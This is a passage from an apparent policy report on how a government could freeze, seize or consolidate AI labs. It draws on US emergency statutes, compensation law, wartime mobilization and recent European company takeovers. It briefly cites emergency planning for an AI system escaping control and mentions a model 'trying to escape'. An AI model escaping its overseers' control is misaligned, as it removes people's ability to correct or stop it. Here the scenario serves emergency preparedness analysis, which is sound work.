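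Presidents still use the law often. Trump invoked it on August 26, 2026, in *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026). The order lets the energy secretary prohibit transactions with foreign entities considered security risks (Willrich, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, 2026). A similar order about AI could stop a lab from selling assets to a foreign buyer or paying for a data center abroad.

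The law's main limit is that it requires a foreign connection, so it gives the president no general power over a deal between two Americans. The president can confiscate property, rather than just freeze it, only when the United States has been attacked or is engaged in armed hostilities, and only if the property belongs to foreigners linked to the attack or the hostilities. The law also largely exempts "information or informational materials". A federal judge relied partly on that exemption in September 2020 to block a ban on new downloads of the video app TikTok. A lab that wanted to publish its weights would probably claim the same exemption.

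Export controls have already worked once, when an order in June made Anthropic withdraw two models. They are better suited to stopping a quiet transfer of weights abroad than publication, because export rules have long exempted software and information that anyone can get for free. Officials would want lawyers to determine well before an emergency whether a lab could escape the rules by publishing first.

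Two older laws let the government take physical possession of facilities. Section 706 of the Communications Act could perhaps be read to cover a data center's network connections, which would let the government stop a lab from uploading its weights. The president would first have to proclaim at least a threat of war. The Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces. Congress wrote that provision in 1948 with factories in mind, and no court has decided whether a company's model weights could count as such goods.

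| Law | What the government could do to a lab | Does it reach ownership? | Does the government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I, priorities | Get service before other customers | No | The price of the service |
| DPA Title I, contracts and allocation | Compel some work and direct who gets the output | No | For the work, and possibly more if the order amounts to a taking |
| DPA Title VII | Demand information | No | Usually not |
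| Emergency economic powers | Block deals and transfers with a foreign interest | Only for some foreign property, during hostilities | Usually not for a freeze |
| Export controls | Forbid transfers without a license | No | Usually not |
| Communications Act, Section 706 | Close or control communications facilities | Temporary control only | Yes, for use or control |
| Military Selective Service Act | Occupy a plant that refuses a military order | Possession, without title | Yes |

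None of these laws lets a president order several private companies to merge. Britain's war legislation and a Dutch act of 1952 gave ministers much broader powers over firms in advance, but the United States has no general equivalent. A lawful forced consolidation would almost certainly need a new statute. Unless Congress passed one beforehand, the decision would take weeks at best to gain legal force, however good the draft orders were.

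### When the government owes compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually market value, when it takes private property for public use. For a frontier lab, that would be an enormous sum, but it needn't delay a takeover because the government can generally pay afterward as long as the owners have a reliable way to claim the money.

Temporary control can count as a taking too. In 1951, the Supreme Court decided that the government owed a coal company for losses incurred while the government ran its mine to prevent a wartime strike. In a 1949 case about a laundry the Army had taken over, the Court held that compensation had to cover the value of customer relationships as well as the building and machines. In 1984, it accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so model weights probably can be as well.

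Orders that only restrict an owner cost the government much less than taking over the property. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to mining metals needed for the war. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that they were owed nothing, because the government had never occupied or used the mines. By that reasoning, a short freeze on moving or publishing weights would probably cost the government little or nothing, while running a lab under a state-appointed administrator could cost a great deal. Officials therefore have a financial reason to impose a freeze before they settle who will own the lab.

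### Truman and the steel mills

President Truman tried to take over an industry without a statute authorizing it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike, and Truman feared that troops would run short of weapons and ammunition. On the evening of April 8, a few hours before the strike was due, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills.

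The seizure was very fast. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the government, and the mills kept running. The government gained practical control easily because steel mills can't be moved quickly and the union was happy to work for the government while it waited for a raise.

The courts also moved quickly. A judge refused the companies a restraining order on April 9, but on April 29 another district judge, David Pine, ruled against Truman, and Pine issued an injunction the next day. An appeals court suspended it within hours. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard it on May 12 and 13, and ruled 6–3 against the government on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The seizure had lasted 55 days. The workers then began the strike Truman had tried to prevent, which lasted more than seven weeks.

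Truman could lawfully have asked a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days under a 1947 labor law. He could also have used Title II of the DPA, which was still in force, but government lawyers considered its procedure for taking property "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". He skipped the slow legal route to save time, and lost the mills as a result.

Judges still use the three categories in Jackson's concurring opinion. A president who acts with Congress's authorization, express or implied, has the most power. If Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it, the president is in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends on events. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power, and can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had passed laws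 on seizing property and Truman hadn't followed them.

A government takeover of AI labs under the Defense Production Act (DPA) could fall into any of Justice Jackson's three Youngstown categories. The government would say that the DPA's allocation power authorizes it. If a judge disagreed, the government would argue that the takeover falls in the "zone of twilight" because Congress has never addressed the seizure of AI labs. The labs would reply that Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire, though letting a law lapse is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than voting a power down.

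The steel case may be an unfair comparison for a real AI emergency. Some of the justices doubted that the country was as short of steel as Truman said, and judges might be slower to intervene if officials could show them a model that was trying to escape. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling for the Pentagon also suggests that some judges will defer heavily to the government. But the Supreme Court has recently been willing to examine the laws that presidents cite in emergencies. Abramsky reports that Goitein counts four recent cases, including the one on tariffs, in which the Court accepted the emergency but found that the law didn't grant the power Trump claimed.

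Losing in court would also do the government more harm with AI labs than it did with steel. The mills went back to their owners largely unchanged. A lab that got its weights back after a failed takeover would know for certain that the government wanted them, and might expect a second attempt with better legal preparation. Its preemption window would reopen, and the government would have lost the advantage of surprise. Rozenshtein expects a lab facing a DPA order to comply under protest, since refusing is a crime, and immediately ask for a restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A government acting on a weak legal basis might therefore hold the weights for less than a week and leave the lab with more reason to publish them than before.

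### Plans for an AI emergency

The most detailed public proposal for preparing in advance is a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues. They imagined three emergencies: an AI system escapes control, a foreign state steals a powerful model, and criminals use a published model to make biological weapons. For each, they asked whether the government would notice the danger, whether the news would reach someone senior, and whether that person could respond.

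Wasil and colleagues advise that in the first 48 hours of a loss of control, the government should halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and call together AI and national-security experts. Nationalization comes later, at some point over the following weeks to years. They think the United States would probably nationalize AI development in that situation, but they present this as speculation about what senior officials would decide.

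To make those 48 hours possible, they want an office dedicated to AI emergencies and written plans for specific scenarios. A plan could include a flowchart, the triggers for using it, and contact details for people at the labs and the companies that supply their computing power. They also recommend regular drills, which would help with practical control in ways a draft order can't. Inspectors inside the labs and regular interviews with employees would make officials more likely to hear about a danger early.

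The proposals need the labs' help and don't depend on surprising them. Lab employees would be the first to notice a dangerous capability and would know how to shut the system down. A lab that thought the resident inspector was there to prepare a seizure would probably tell the inspector as little as possible.

Little of it has become binding federal policy. When the paper came out, Biden's reporting rules were in force, and Wasil and colleagues called them a useful first step that Congress or the president should strengthen. Trump's June 2026 order, which replaced those rules, relies on voluntary participation. It does direct national-security agencies to create a framework for evaluating AI risks and set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Trump's Super Intelligence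 Force looks a little like an emergency office, but it has no budget or legal powers.

The 2024 paper also recommended settling in advance which agency does what, which officials still hadn't done when they restricted Fable 5 in June.

An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June comes closest to the proposed plans. It would require a federal department to write preparedness plans for AI crises, including how it would coordinate with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters, and to identify gaps in its own authority. Congress could use the list of gaps to fill them before an emergency. Until then, the list would be just as useful to a lab that wanted to know what the government couldn't stop it from doing, so officials would have a good reason to keep at least part of it classified.

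## What secret wartime mobilization shows

Governments preparing for the two world wars also had to decide which emergency plans to publish and which to hide. Britain drafted sweeping powers in private in the 1930s and asked Parliament for them days before the war began. The United States took over its railroads in 1917 under a law that had been public for more than a year. In the Second World War, it paid for the atomic bomb with money that nearly every member of Congress approved without knowing its purpose.

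### Britain's emergency powers in 1939

Britain entered the First World War with no emergency legislation ready. Samuel Hoare, the Home Secretary in 1939, recalled that his predecessor came to the House of Commons in August 1914 with no draft bill and only half a sheet of notes, according to Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates. Ministers had to return to Parliament for about half a dozen defence bills, and people who challenged their orders in court often won. According to *Organisation at the Centre*, a chapter of Britain's official war history, these embarrassments led officials to prepare their legislation for the next war more thoroughly than perhaps anything else.

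The Government War Book was Britain's master plan for moving from peace to war. Under it, ministers would rush through a bill creating new ministries, then set up departments for areas such as food, shipping and economic warfare. The plan left some choices open, including how the prime minister would organize a war cabinet. Officials drafted the emergency powers separately, as a bill and a code of regulations.

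| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1924 | Officials begin studying what powers a future war would require |
| July 1937 | The Committee of Imperial Defence approves a draft bill and draft regulations |
| April 1939 | The Cabinet agrees to seek the powers when an emergency begins, without waiting for war |
| August 22, 1939 | The Cabinet decides to ask Parliament to pass the bill in a single day |
| August 24, 6:45 p.m. | Hoare opens the main debate in the Commons |
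| August 24, 9:30 p.m. | The House of Lords takes up the bill |
| August 24, after 10 p.m. | The bill becomes law |
| August 25 | The government makes its first regulations |
| September 3 | Britain declares war on Germany |

The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act let ministers make whatever regulations they thought necessary for public safety, defence and essential supplies. They could detain people, suspend other laws, and take possession or control of any property except land. The first list alone contained 104 regulations, according to the 1939 press report *Safety of the Realm*.

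Parliament could change little of the bill that evening. Opposition leaders had seen it beforehand and persuaded Hoare to limit it to 12 months, after which both Houses would have to vote to extend it. Hoare refused a proposal that every regulation should lapse unless Parliament approved it, because there might be hundreds in a year. Instead, either House could annul a regulation within 28 days. Some MPs asked for a two-month limit unless war broke out. One of them complained that ministers had no doubt kept the bill "in their pigeon-hole for some time", as Hansard records, and wanted a full debate once the crisis had passed. Hoare refused the debate too, and the Commons passed the bill without amendment.

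Hoare promised MPs that the government wouldn't intern people or censor the press before hostilities began, and wouldn't use the regulations to settle labour disputes. He had given trade union leaders the same assurance about labour disputes the day before.

Parliament had more influence once the regulations were in force. On October 31, Dingle Foot, a Liberal MP, moved to annul an order that let the Home Secretary detain people without trial and criminalized some attempts to influence public opinion, according to Hansard's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939* (1939). After a stormy debate, Hoare promised to consult the Opposition and bring back amended regulations, according to the Waikato Times' *Emergency Powers* (1939). The courts did less, since Britain's highest court decided during the war that judges couldn't ask whether the Home Secretary's reasons for detaining someone were reasonable.

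Britain's experience supports having a bill ready. Ministers went from a Cabinet decision to a law in two days, faster than the seven-day open process in the earlier worked example, and they didn't need a secret legal theory. But Parliament could already see a war coming when they asked it to act.

Secret wartime mobilization also shows that powers prepared in advance can escape scrutiny. The planners had marked the detention power for ministers to examine at the last minute, but in the rush of August 1939 nobody found the time. Plans for controlling industry were still rudimentary, so the government took very broad powers over it rather than risk having too little power later. An order to take over AI labs could easily be just as broad if officials didn't know which powers they would need.

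### The money that left Britain first

The clearest preemptive move of 1939 was sending money abroad before the government could stop it. On the day of the debate, the Chancellor of the Exchequer was still appealing to people not to do so. Arthur Greenwood, speaking for Labour, said there should be "no question of appeals", since the government was about to have the power to stop them. *Organisation at the Centre* estimates that the delay in imposing exchange control, the rules that restrict moving money out of a country, cost perhaps £200 million. That was roughly ten weeks of total government spending, which ran at about £20 million a week in the first two months of the war.

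Supporters of surprise could reasonably use this as evidence for premise 1, that warned owners act first. But hiding the draft regulations wouldn't have helped, because the money was leaving in response to the crisis itself, and anyone could see without a leak that controls might be coming. The official history gives exchange control as an example of how hard it was to time each regulation. An earlier freeze would have saved some of the £200 million whether or not anyone had known that officials were drafting one.

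Officials kept the same general approach after the war. In later War Books, now held by the National Archives, they assumed the government would present a new emergency powers bill to Parliament at the start of another war. They also ran an exercise called Felstead that simulated ministers' discussions in a crisis.

### The American railroads in 1917

The closest American precedent for a forced consolidation of AI labs is probably federal control of the railroads. For 26 months the government ran competing private companies as a single system, and it suspended the antitrust laws to do so. Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* that the government rented the lines from the companies, which it never owned, and paid them a standard return.

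In 1916, Congress passed an army spending law that let the president take over transportation systems in wartime. The railroads therefore knew that a takeover was possible when the United States entered the war in April 1917. They responded by voluntarily coordinating their traffic through the Railroads' War Board, partly to avoid a takeover, according to EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime*. Their best defense was to make themselves useful, because they couldn't move their tracks elsewhere.

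It didn't work, and by December the system was so jammed that supplies were piling up because nobody could load and ship them. On December 26, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the secretary of war to take possession on December 28, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* recounts. Wilson could act on two days' notice because Congress had authorized the seizure by statute more than a year before. Truman had no such statute when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and he lost them within two months.

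Congress ratified the takeover in March 1918, almost three months after it began. The law set compensation at the railroads' average operating income over the previous three years, according to *Railroad Control Act 40 Stat. 451 (1918)*. The payments eventually came to just over $1 billion, as Financial History (2024) reports. The law also guaranteed that the companies would get their lines back within 21 months of a peace treaty. Until it passed, the owners had no statutory promise of compensation or of the railroads' return.

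The new administration cut nonessential passenger services and ordered more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 steam engines to standard designs, for a total of $380 million, according to *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, whom Wilson put in charge, knew the government couldn't direct two million workers by itself, so he relied on the existing organization. Claussen notes in *Railroad Administration, U.S.* that wages rose and the government recognized the eight-hour day.

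*U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* concludes that the railroads functioned efficiently under federal operation and prospered from the improvements. That conclusion concerns the railroads' performance more than value for money. The government guaranteed the owners' income whatever the lines earned, so taxpayers carried the risk of a loss. When the lines returned to private control on March 1, 1920, the government also guaranteed the companies six months of profit and agreed to pay them more than $530 million.

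A government taking over AI labs could copy much of this, including the public power, the temporary control and the promised return date. The compensation formula would work badly, because a lab that had lost money for three years while building a valuable model would have no operating income to average, and its owners would get nothing. That would give them a strong reason to resist the takeover.

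Returning an AI lab's property would also be harder than returning a railroad, which is worth roughly as much after two years of government operation as before. An AI model can be obsolete in months, and once officials have merged several labs' research, it isn't clear what each lab would get back.

### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project's funding was secret, as were its plans. At first the War Department paid for the project with money Congress had already approved for other broad uses, chiefly funds for the Army Corps of Engineers and a category called "Expediting Production". By 1944 the project needed more money than the department could find in those funds.

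Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and science adviser Vannevar Bush then explained the bomb to the House's three most senior leaders and asked them for money and silence. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that the three leaders approved "without reservation". They also agreed to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question certain items. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) lists four senators who also knew, which brings the total to seven of the 531 members of Congress.

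Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, reports that $800 million for the Manhattan Project was hidden in a military spending bill in 1944, under "expediting production". Edmondson found no sign in the floor debates that anyone had questioned it. Officials telephoned one senator an hour before his briefing to invite him, and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going.

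But the rest of Congress couldn't miss a project of this size for long. Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members in his February 1945 *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. By then the project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. Constituents had been telling their representatives about waste and expensive housing. A Senate committee under Harry Truman had wanted to visit the plant in Washington State, and the War Department had refused.

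Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who investigated military waste, was harder to put off. He sat on the subcommittee that approved the Army's money, and he threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them that the project was vital, that the best companies in the country were building it, and that he himself didn't know what it was. Afterward he recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, and letting a small, carefully chosen group of legislators visit. Engel eventually got to see the Tennessee site.

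The bomb went from a deep secret to a shallow one for much of Congress, as members learned that the War Department was hiding something enormous but not what it was. The secret held because a few trusted leaders vouched for the project and the country was at war. Senator Truman dropped his inquiry into the project at Stimson's request and learned what it was only after he became president.

### How the government took the land

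At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the project's main sites, the government took land openly but kept its reasons secret. On October 6, 1942, its lawyers asked a federal court for 56,200 acres, and the court gave the government possession from the next day. Tennessee History for Kids' *Oak Ridge Letter* reproduces a notice that gave a family about three weeks to leave its farm, with a deadline of December 1.

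Owners could challenge the price but couldn't delay the project. The government deposited its estimated price with the court, and owners could usually withdraw three quarters of it while they argued for more. Manhattan District (1947), the project's internal history, records that juries set the price of 149 tracts, awarding 41% more than the first appraisals. Across the whole site, the government paid about 21% more than its appraisers had first proposed.

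Secrecy made these disputes worse. Because officials would say nothing about the project, people decided that a large private company was behind it and that the War Department was abusing its power to take land. A House subcommittee began hearing landowners' complaints in August 1943. According to the internal history, a statement containing "some simple harmless facts" might have avoided part of the trouble, but nobody could have foreseen this at the time.

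The Oak Ridge procedure would suit data centers fairly well, since a court could give officials possession at once and settle the price later. It would help little with model weights, because the public court filing would warn the lab.

### What Soviet spies knew

Soviet intelligence knew about the bomb effort years before most of Congress did. It first heard of British and American interest in an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan Project formally existed, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a U.S. Energy Department history. That was more than two years before Stimson briefed the House leaders.

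Some of the Soviet Union's warning about the Allied atomic bomb project came from the secrecy itself. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin because British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission. AI labs could give the same kind of signal to a foreign government, or to each other, if their researchers went quiet after officials approached them.

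Groves divided the work so that each group knew as little as possible about the others, but Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass still passed information to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. They were there at the same time, and none of them knew about the other two. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

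Security officers handled more than 1,500 smaller lapses in which secret information reached people who weren't supposed to have it, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). If 120,000 people had worked on the project for three years, that would be about one case a year for every 240 workers, or roughly a thousand times the leak rate that Grimes assumed. The comparison is loose, because most of these cases seem to have been careless disclosures, and few workers knew enough to give away the whole project. But it suggests that the higher leak rates considered earlier are realistic for a large workforce.

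The officials also thought they had kept the project's secrets. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a 1944 page of the project's internal history that credits prompt investigation with stopping any substantial loss of information. Officials planning a takeover could likewise believe their plan was still secret after a lab had quietly learned of it.

The Manhattan Project did keep its secret from Germany and Japan, the enemies its leaders worried about most. German physicists heard rumors and suspected that an Allied bomb project existed, but no German spy infiltrated it. A secret can leak to one party and still surprise another. This is less reassuring for a forced consolidation, because a single lab that was warned could publish its model weights.

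### How well the comparison with AI holds up

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons accepts that the comparison is a useful warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person, but quotes two other experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the ability of AI company heads to release a powerful general-purpose model to the public.

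A good reply is that the wartime cases are evidence about governments, whether or not AI resembles a bomb. They show how quickly a legislature can act, how many people a large project needs and how well officials keep secrets. The possibility of public release may even strengthen the argument for acting quickly, since Groves never had to worry that a contractor would publish the design overnight. The reply works for premises 3 and 4, which are mostly about what officials can do. It is much weaker for premise 1, because how a company responds to a warning depends on what it owns and what it wants.

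The biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and a surprise takeover of AI labs is probably whether the companies are willing. The firms that built the Manhattan Project's plants worked for the government under contract and helped keep the secret. In a surprise takeover, officials would have to keep the plan secret from the labs, so they couldn't ask the labs to help design it without warning them.

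The assets were different too. The government could take railroads and farmland on short notice, without needing to hide its legal power to do so, because they couldn't be moved. Governments did much worse with things that could move. Money left Britain before exchange controls arrived, and the bomb's design reached Moscow despite a very large security effort. Data centers are like the railroads in this respect, and model weights are more like the money and the design. These are only a few cases, and spies stealing a design are not the same as owners moving their own property. Still, the wartime successes are mostly evidence about seizing data centers, which would be the easiest part of a lab to seize anyway.

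Staff would also be harder to keep. During the war, when American officials suspected scientists of contact with Soviet agents, they had some of them drafted and assigned away from sensitive work. The British government wasn't ready to ask for powers to direct civilian labor even when war began in September 1939, and Parliament granted them only in May 1940, as France was collapsing. An American government seizing labs in peacetime would have to persuade researchers to stay. Most of the atomic spies acted out of political conviction, and many AI researchers have strong views about who should control the technology, so higher pay might not be enough.

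The emergencies of 1917 and 1939 were also visible to the public. MPs who passed the 1939 Act in one evening could read about Danzig in the newspapers, and Americans could see the freight piling up. An AI emergency might consist of one alarming result on a classified test. Legislators would then have to rely largely on the government's account of the danger to judge whether such broad powers were necessary. MPs were willing to hand over property quickly, but not the ordinary criminal courts. Even in July 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, Parliament spent five days debating a bill for special courts in war zones.

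It is unclear whether Congress could keep a comparable secret today. Pry suggests that heightened partisanship might make the level of trust that existed during the war impossible. Edmondson heard similar doubts from people who work in Congress, many of whom thought a member would rush to tell the press. Edmondson is less sure that would happen, because senior members of the national-security committees tend to be discreet and officials would probably brief only a few of them.

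But even a perfectly discreet Congress could give only limited help in secret. The Manhattan Project needed hidden money, but it already had the legal authority, because a public law of 1940 let the secretary of war build plants for military equipment. A few congressional leaders could hide money for a takeover of AI labs in much the same way, and the government could use it to hire engineers and rent secure buildings. A hidden budget line couldn't give the president the power to merge private companies, though. That would require a vote in both houses, which the labs would see.

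## Three government takeovers made to stop owners acting first

Since 2022, three European governments have each taken control of an industrial company in peacetime because they thought its owner was shutting it down or moving it abroad. Germany appointed a trustee to run the gas company Gazprom Germania after its Russian parent signed it over to an obscure buyer, which ordered its liquidation. Britain took charge of its last blast furnaces while their Chinese owner was letting them run out of raw materials. The Netherlands restricted the chipmaker Nexperia because officials believed its chief executive was moving the business abroad. In each case the owner was unwilling and the government was in a hurry, so these takeovers are closer to a takeover of AI labs than most wartime ones are.

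### Gazprom Germania, 2022

Gazprom Germania was the holding company for the Russian state gas company's business in Germany and other European countries. It traded gas, ran storage sites and some pipelines, and had revenue of €12.7 billion in 2020. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany still depended on Russian gas.

*The curious case of Gazprom Germania*, an account by the law firm Linklaters, describes what Gazprom did between March 25 and April 1. Gazprom transferred all its shares in the German company to a Russian firm called Gazprom Export Business Services. A second Russian firm, JSC Palmary, then acquired 0.1% of the shares in the first firm but 100% of its voting rights. German officials couldn't tell who was behind either firm, and public sources suggested that Palmary's chief executive was a DJ with no experience in energy. Right after the transfers, the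 new owner announced the voluntary liquidation of the whole group.

German law already required investors from outside Europe to notify the economy ministry before acquiring 10% or more of the votes in a company that runs critical infrastructure. Until the ministry approved, the deal was provisionally invalid and the buyer couldn't use its votes, so the new owner had no legal right to liquidate anything. But managers who obeyed the order could have started dismantling the company while officials were still reviewing the deal, and the ministry wanted to prevent that.

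On Monday, April 4, the ministry, known as BMWK, appointed the federal network regulator as trustee until September 30 and published the order in the Federal Gazette the same day. The order gave the regulator all the shareholders' voting rights but left ownership unchanged. The regulator could dismiss managers, appoint new ones and give them instructions, and the company needed the regulator's approval to dispose of assets.

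This power came from a public law, but the ministry had never used it to intervene in a deal, and Linklaters wrote that the announcement came "out of the blue". The government had to hide its decision for only a few days, and it had no reason to hide anything once the regulator was in charge.

The first order also gave officials time to prepare a longer-lasting one. On June 17 the ministry replaced the first order with a trusteeship that ran until December 15 under a different law, the Energy Security Act. On June 20 the company became Securing Energy for Europe, or SEFE, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary for Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE)*. The regulator had to write a letter of comfort to reassure the company's banks, suppliers and customers, and the state arranged a loan from KfW, its development bank.

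A trustee could run the company but couldn't make Russia supply it with gas. In November 2022 the government nationalized SEFE, which the ministry said was close to insolvency, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. By October 2026, more than four years after the first order, Germany was inviting bids for the company, which was estimated to be worth about €6 billion. ntv's *Privatisierung ehemaliger Gazprom-Tochter könnte Milliarden bringen* (2026) raised the question of who is entitled to the proceeds.

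### British Steel, 2025

British Steel's plant in Scunthorpe has the last two working blast furnaces in the United Kingdom. A blast furnace that cools is costly and complicated to restart, so the government thought a sudden closure might end blast-furnace steelmaking in Britain for good. The Chinese company Jingye had bought British Steel in 2020 and, by its own estimate, was losing £700,000 a day by March 2025.

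The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) documents the takeover almost day by day.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 24 | The government offers £500 million to help replace the furnaces with electric ones |
| March 25 | Jingye refuses the offer |
| March 27 | British Steel announces a consultation on closing the furnaces |
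| March 28 | Officials advise ministers not to intervene |
| March 31 | Officials learn that someone is canceling orders for raw materials and diverting cargoes |
| April 2 | The business secretary asks the Treasury for money to buy raw materials |
| April 9–10 | Officials meet Jingye but fail to reach an agreement |
| April 12 | Parliament passes an emergency law, and officials enter the site that evening |
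| April 14 | British Steel appoints an interim chief executive |
| April 15 | Raw materials arrive at the port |
| April 22 | British Steel says both furnaces will keep running |

On March 28, government officials saw "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe", and they had neither a budget nor a legal power to intervene. Two weeks later the plant's finances were no better, but the government had changed its mind because the furnaces might go cold within days, before ministers had decided whether to keep them. Officials learned this in time only because they had asked British Steel's managers for regular updates on the plant's stocks.

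Officials had privately assessed ways to intervene, including emergency legislation, in October 2024, and worked out further costs in March 2025. But in April the department's senior spending official had no time to judge whether the plan was feasible or good value for money, so the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had to order the department in writing to go ahead.

The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act let Reynolds give instructions to steel companies that were about to stop operating. That evening he told British Steel to keep the furnaces running, report daily and admit officials. The plant barred Jingye's representatives from the site and cut off their access to the company's accounts, although Jingye still owned all the shares. Despite the intervention, on April 25 the plant was one day away from falling below its minimum stock of iron ore pellets.

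Jingye had plenty of warning that the government wanted to keep the furnaces going. The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, and the recall of Parliament from its Easter break was public. The lack of secrecy seems to have done little harm. Jingye could perhaps have shut the furnaces sooner, but it would have needed help from workers whose jobs depended on keeping them running.

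#### How much Parliament could check

The government published the bill less than two hours before the debates began. Ghazi reports in *Anything but Ironclad*, an article for the Constitution Society, that the Commons debated it for less than three hours and the Lords for less than four. Parliament had been recalled for a Saturday sitting, which had last happened in 1982, at the start of the Falklands War.

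Ghazi mainly criticizes what the Act lets ministers do afterward. A company that disobeys a direction commits a crime, and the minister can then do anything with the plant that the company could have done to keep it running. But these directions aren't legislation, so Parliament doesn't have to debate or approve them. The Act also has no expiry date, unlike the Coronavirus Act of 2020 and the emergency powers of August 1939.

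Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments that would have ended the powers after a set time or required regular reports and debates, but the House never voted on them. Instead, a minister promised to update Parliament every four sitting weeks and to hold a fuller debate before October. Nothing in the Act enforces the promise to report.

The Department for Business and Trade's *British Steel* (2026), dated February 26, is one of the promised updates. It put spending so far at about £370 million and said the government was still looking for a solution with Jingye. It also referred Parliament to the government's assessment of the Act's impact, published in January, nine months after the Act became law. Regular updates gave members of Parliament something to question ministers about, but they came too late to improve the Act's powers.

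#### The cost, and who owns the plant now

By the end of January 2026 the department had spent £377 million, including £15 million on advisers. At that rate, the total could pass £1.5 billion in 2028, not counting any compensation to Jingye or investment in new furnaces. The National Audit Office found that the department had intervened "without a clear exit strategy" and had no repayment schedule for the money. A government unit had estimated that closure could deprive the local economy of up to £802 million in output over five years and up to 10,000 jobs, but the department hadn't calculated how much of this loss its intervention prevented.

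Ministers eventually decided to take ownership as well. They couldn't agree a commercial sale with Jingye and didn't expect to get one on acceptable terms, according to the UK government's *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*. They introduced a nationalization bill on May 14, 2026 (Caithness Business, *Bill that could nationalise British Steel takes first step through Parliament*, 2026), and it became law on July 15. The government announced the next day that it had nationalized the company.

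The bill to nationalize British Steel spent two months in Parliament, but the company's Chinese owner, Jingye, couldn't use that time to close the furnaces because it had been off the site for more than a year. Jingye says it invested more than £1.2 billion in the plant, and it plans to take legal action over the nationalization (Cassels, 2026, *UK nationalizes British Steel, Jingye challenges legality of takeover*). An independent evaluation will determine whether Jingye receives any compensation (Kirka, 2026, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*).

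Peter Kyle, the business secretary at the time of the nationalization, estimated that the government had already spent £640 million on British Steel, according to InDaily's *UK nationalises British Steel in 'public interest'* (2026). In March, officials had forecast spending close to that amount by the end of June, including the cost of advisers. The Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) gives £555 million by June 18, but counts only working capital such as raw materials and wages. In September the committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, put the continuing cost at £1.3 million a day. It welcomed the rescue but warned that the government still had no credible plan to make the company financially sustainable.

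### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it through a holding company called Yuching. The United States sanctioned Wingtech in late 2024, and in the autumn of 2025 it was about to extend its restrictions to companies at least half owned by sanctioned firms, which would have included Nexperia.

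Nexperia had promised the Dutch government that it would change how the company was run, but a court later found signs that it had stopped keeping its agreements with the economy ministry. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported that Nexperia had also placed very large orders with a struggling Chinese factory in which Nexperia's chief executive had a stake. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands accused the chief executive of improperly transferring "product assets, funds, technology, and knowledge to a foreign entity".

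On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. The 1952 act, which no minister had used before, lets ministers give orders to owners of goods to keep those goods available in an emergency. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year, and covered every subsidiary, branch and office (van Gerven, 2025, *Dutch government seizes control over Nexperia amid national security concerns*). The minister could also block or reverse company decisions, but normal production could continue (Government of the Netherlands, 2025, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*).

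Taylor Wessing points out that the act doesn't explain these powers or set out the conditions the minister must meet before using them. The old, broadly worded law let Karremans act at once, but few people outside the government could have predicted his actions from reading it.

#### Twelve days of secrecy

The Dutch newspaper NRC reported the intervention on Saturday, October 11. The ministry confirmed it the next day, 12 days after the order, and explained it in a letter to parliament on October 14.

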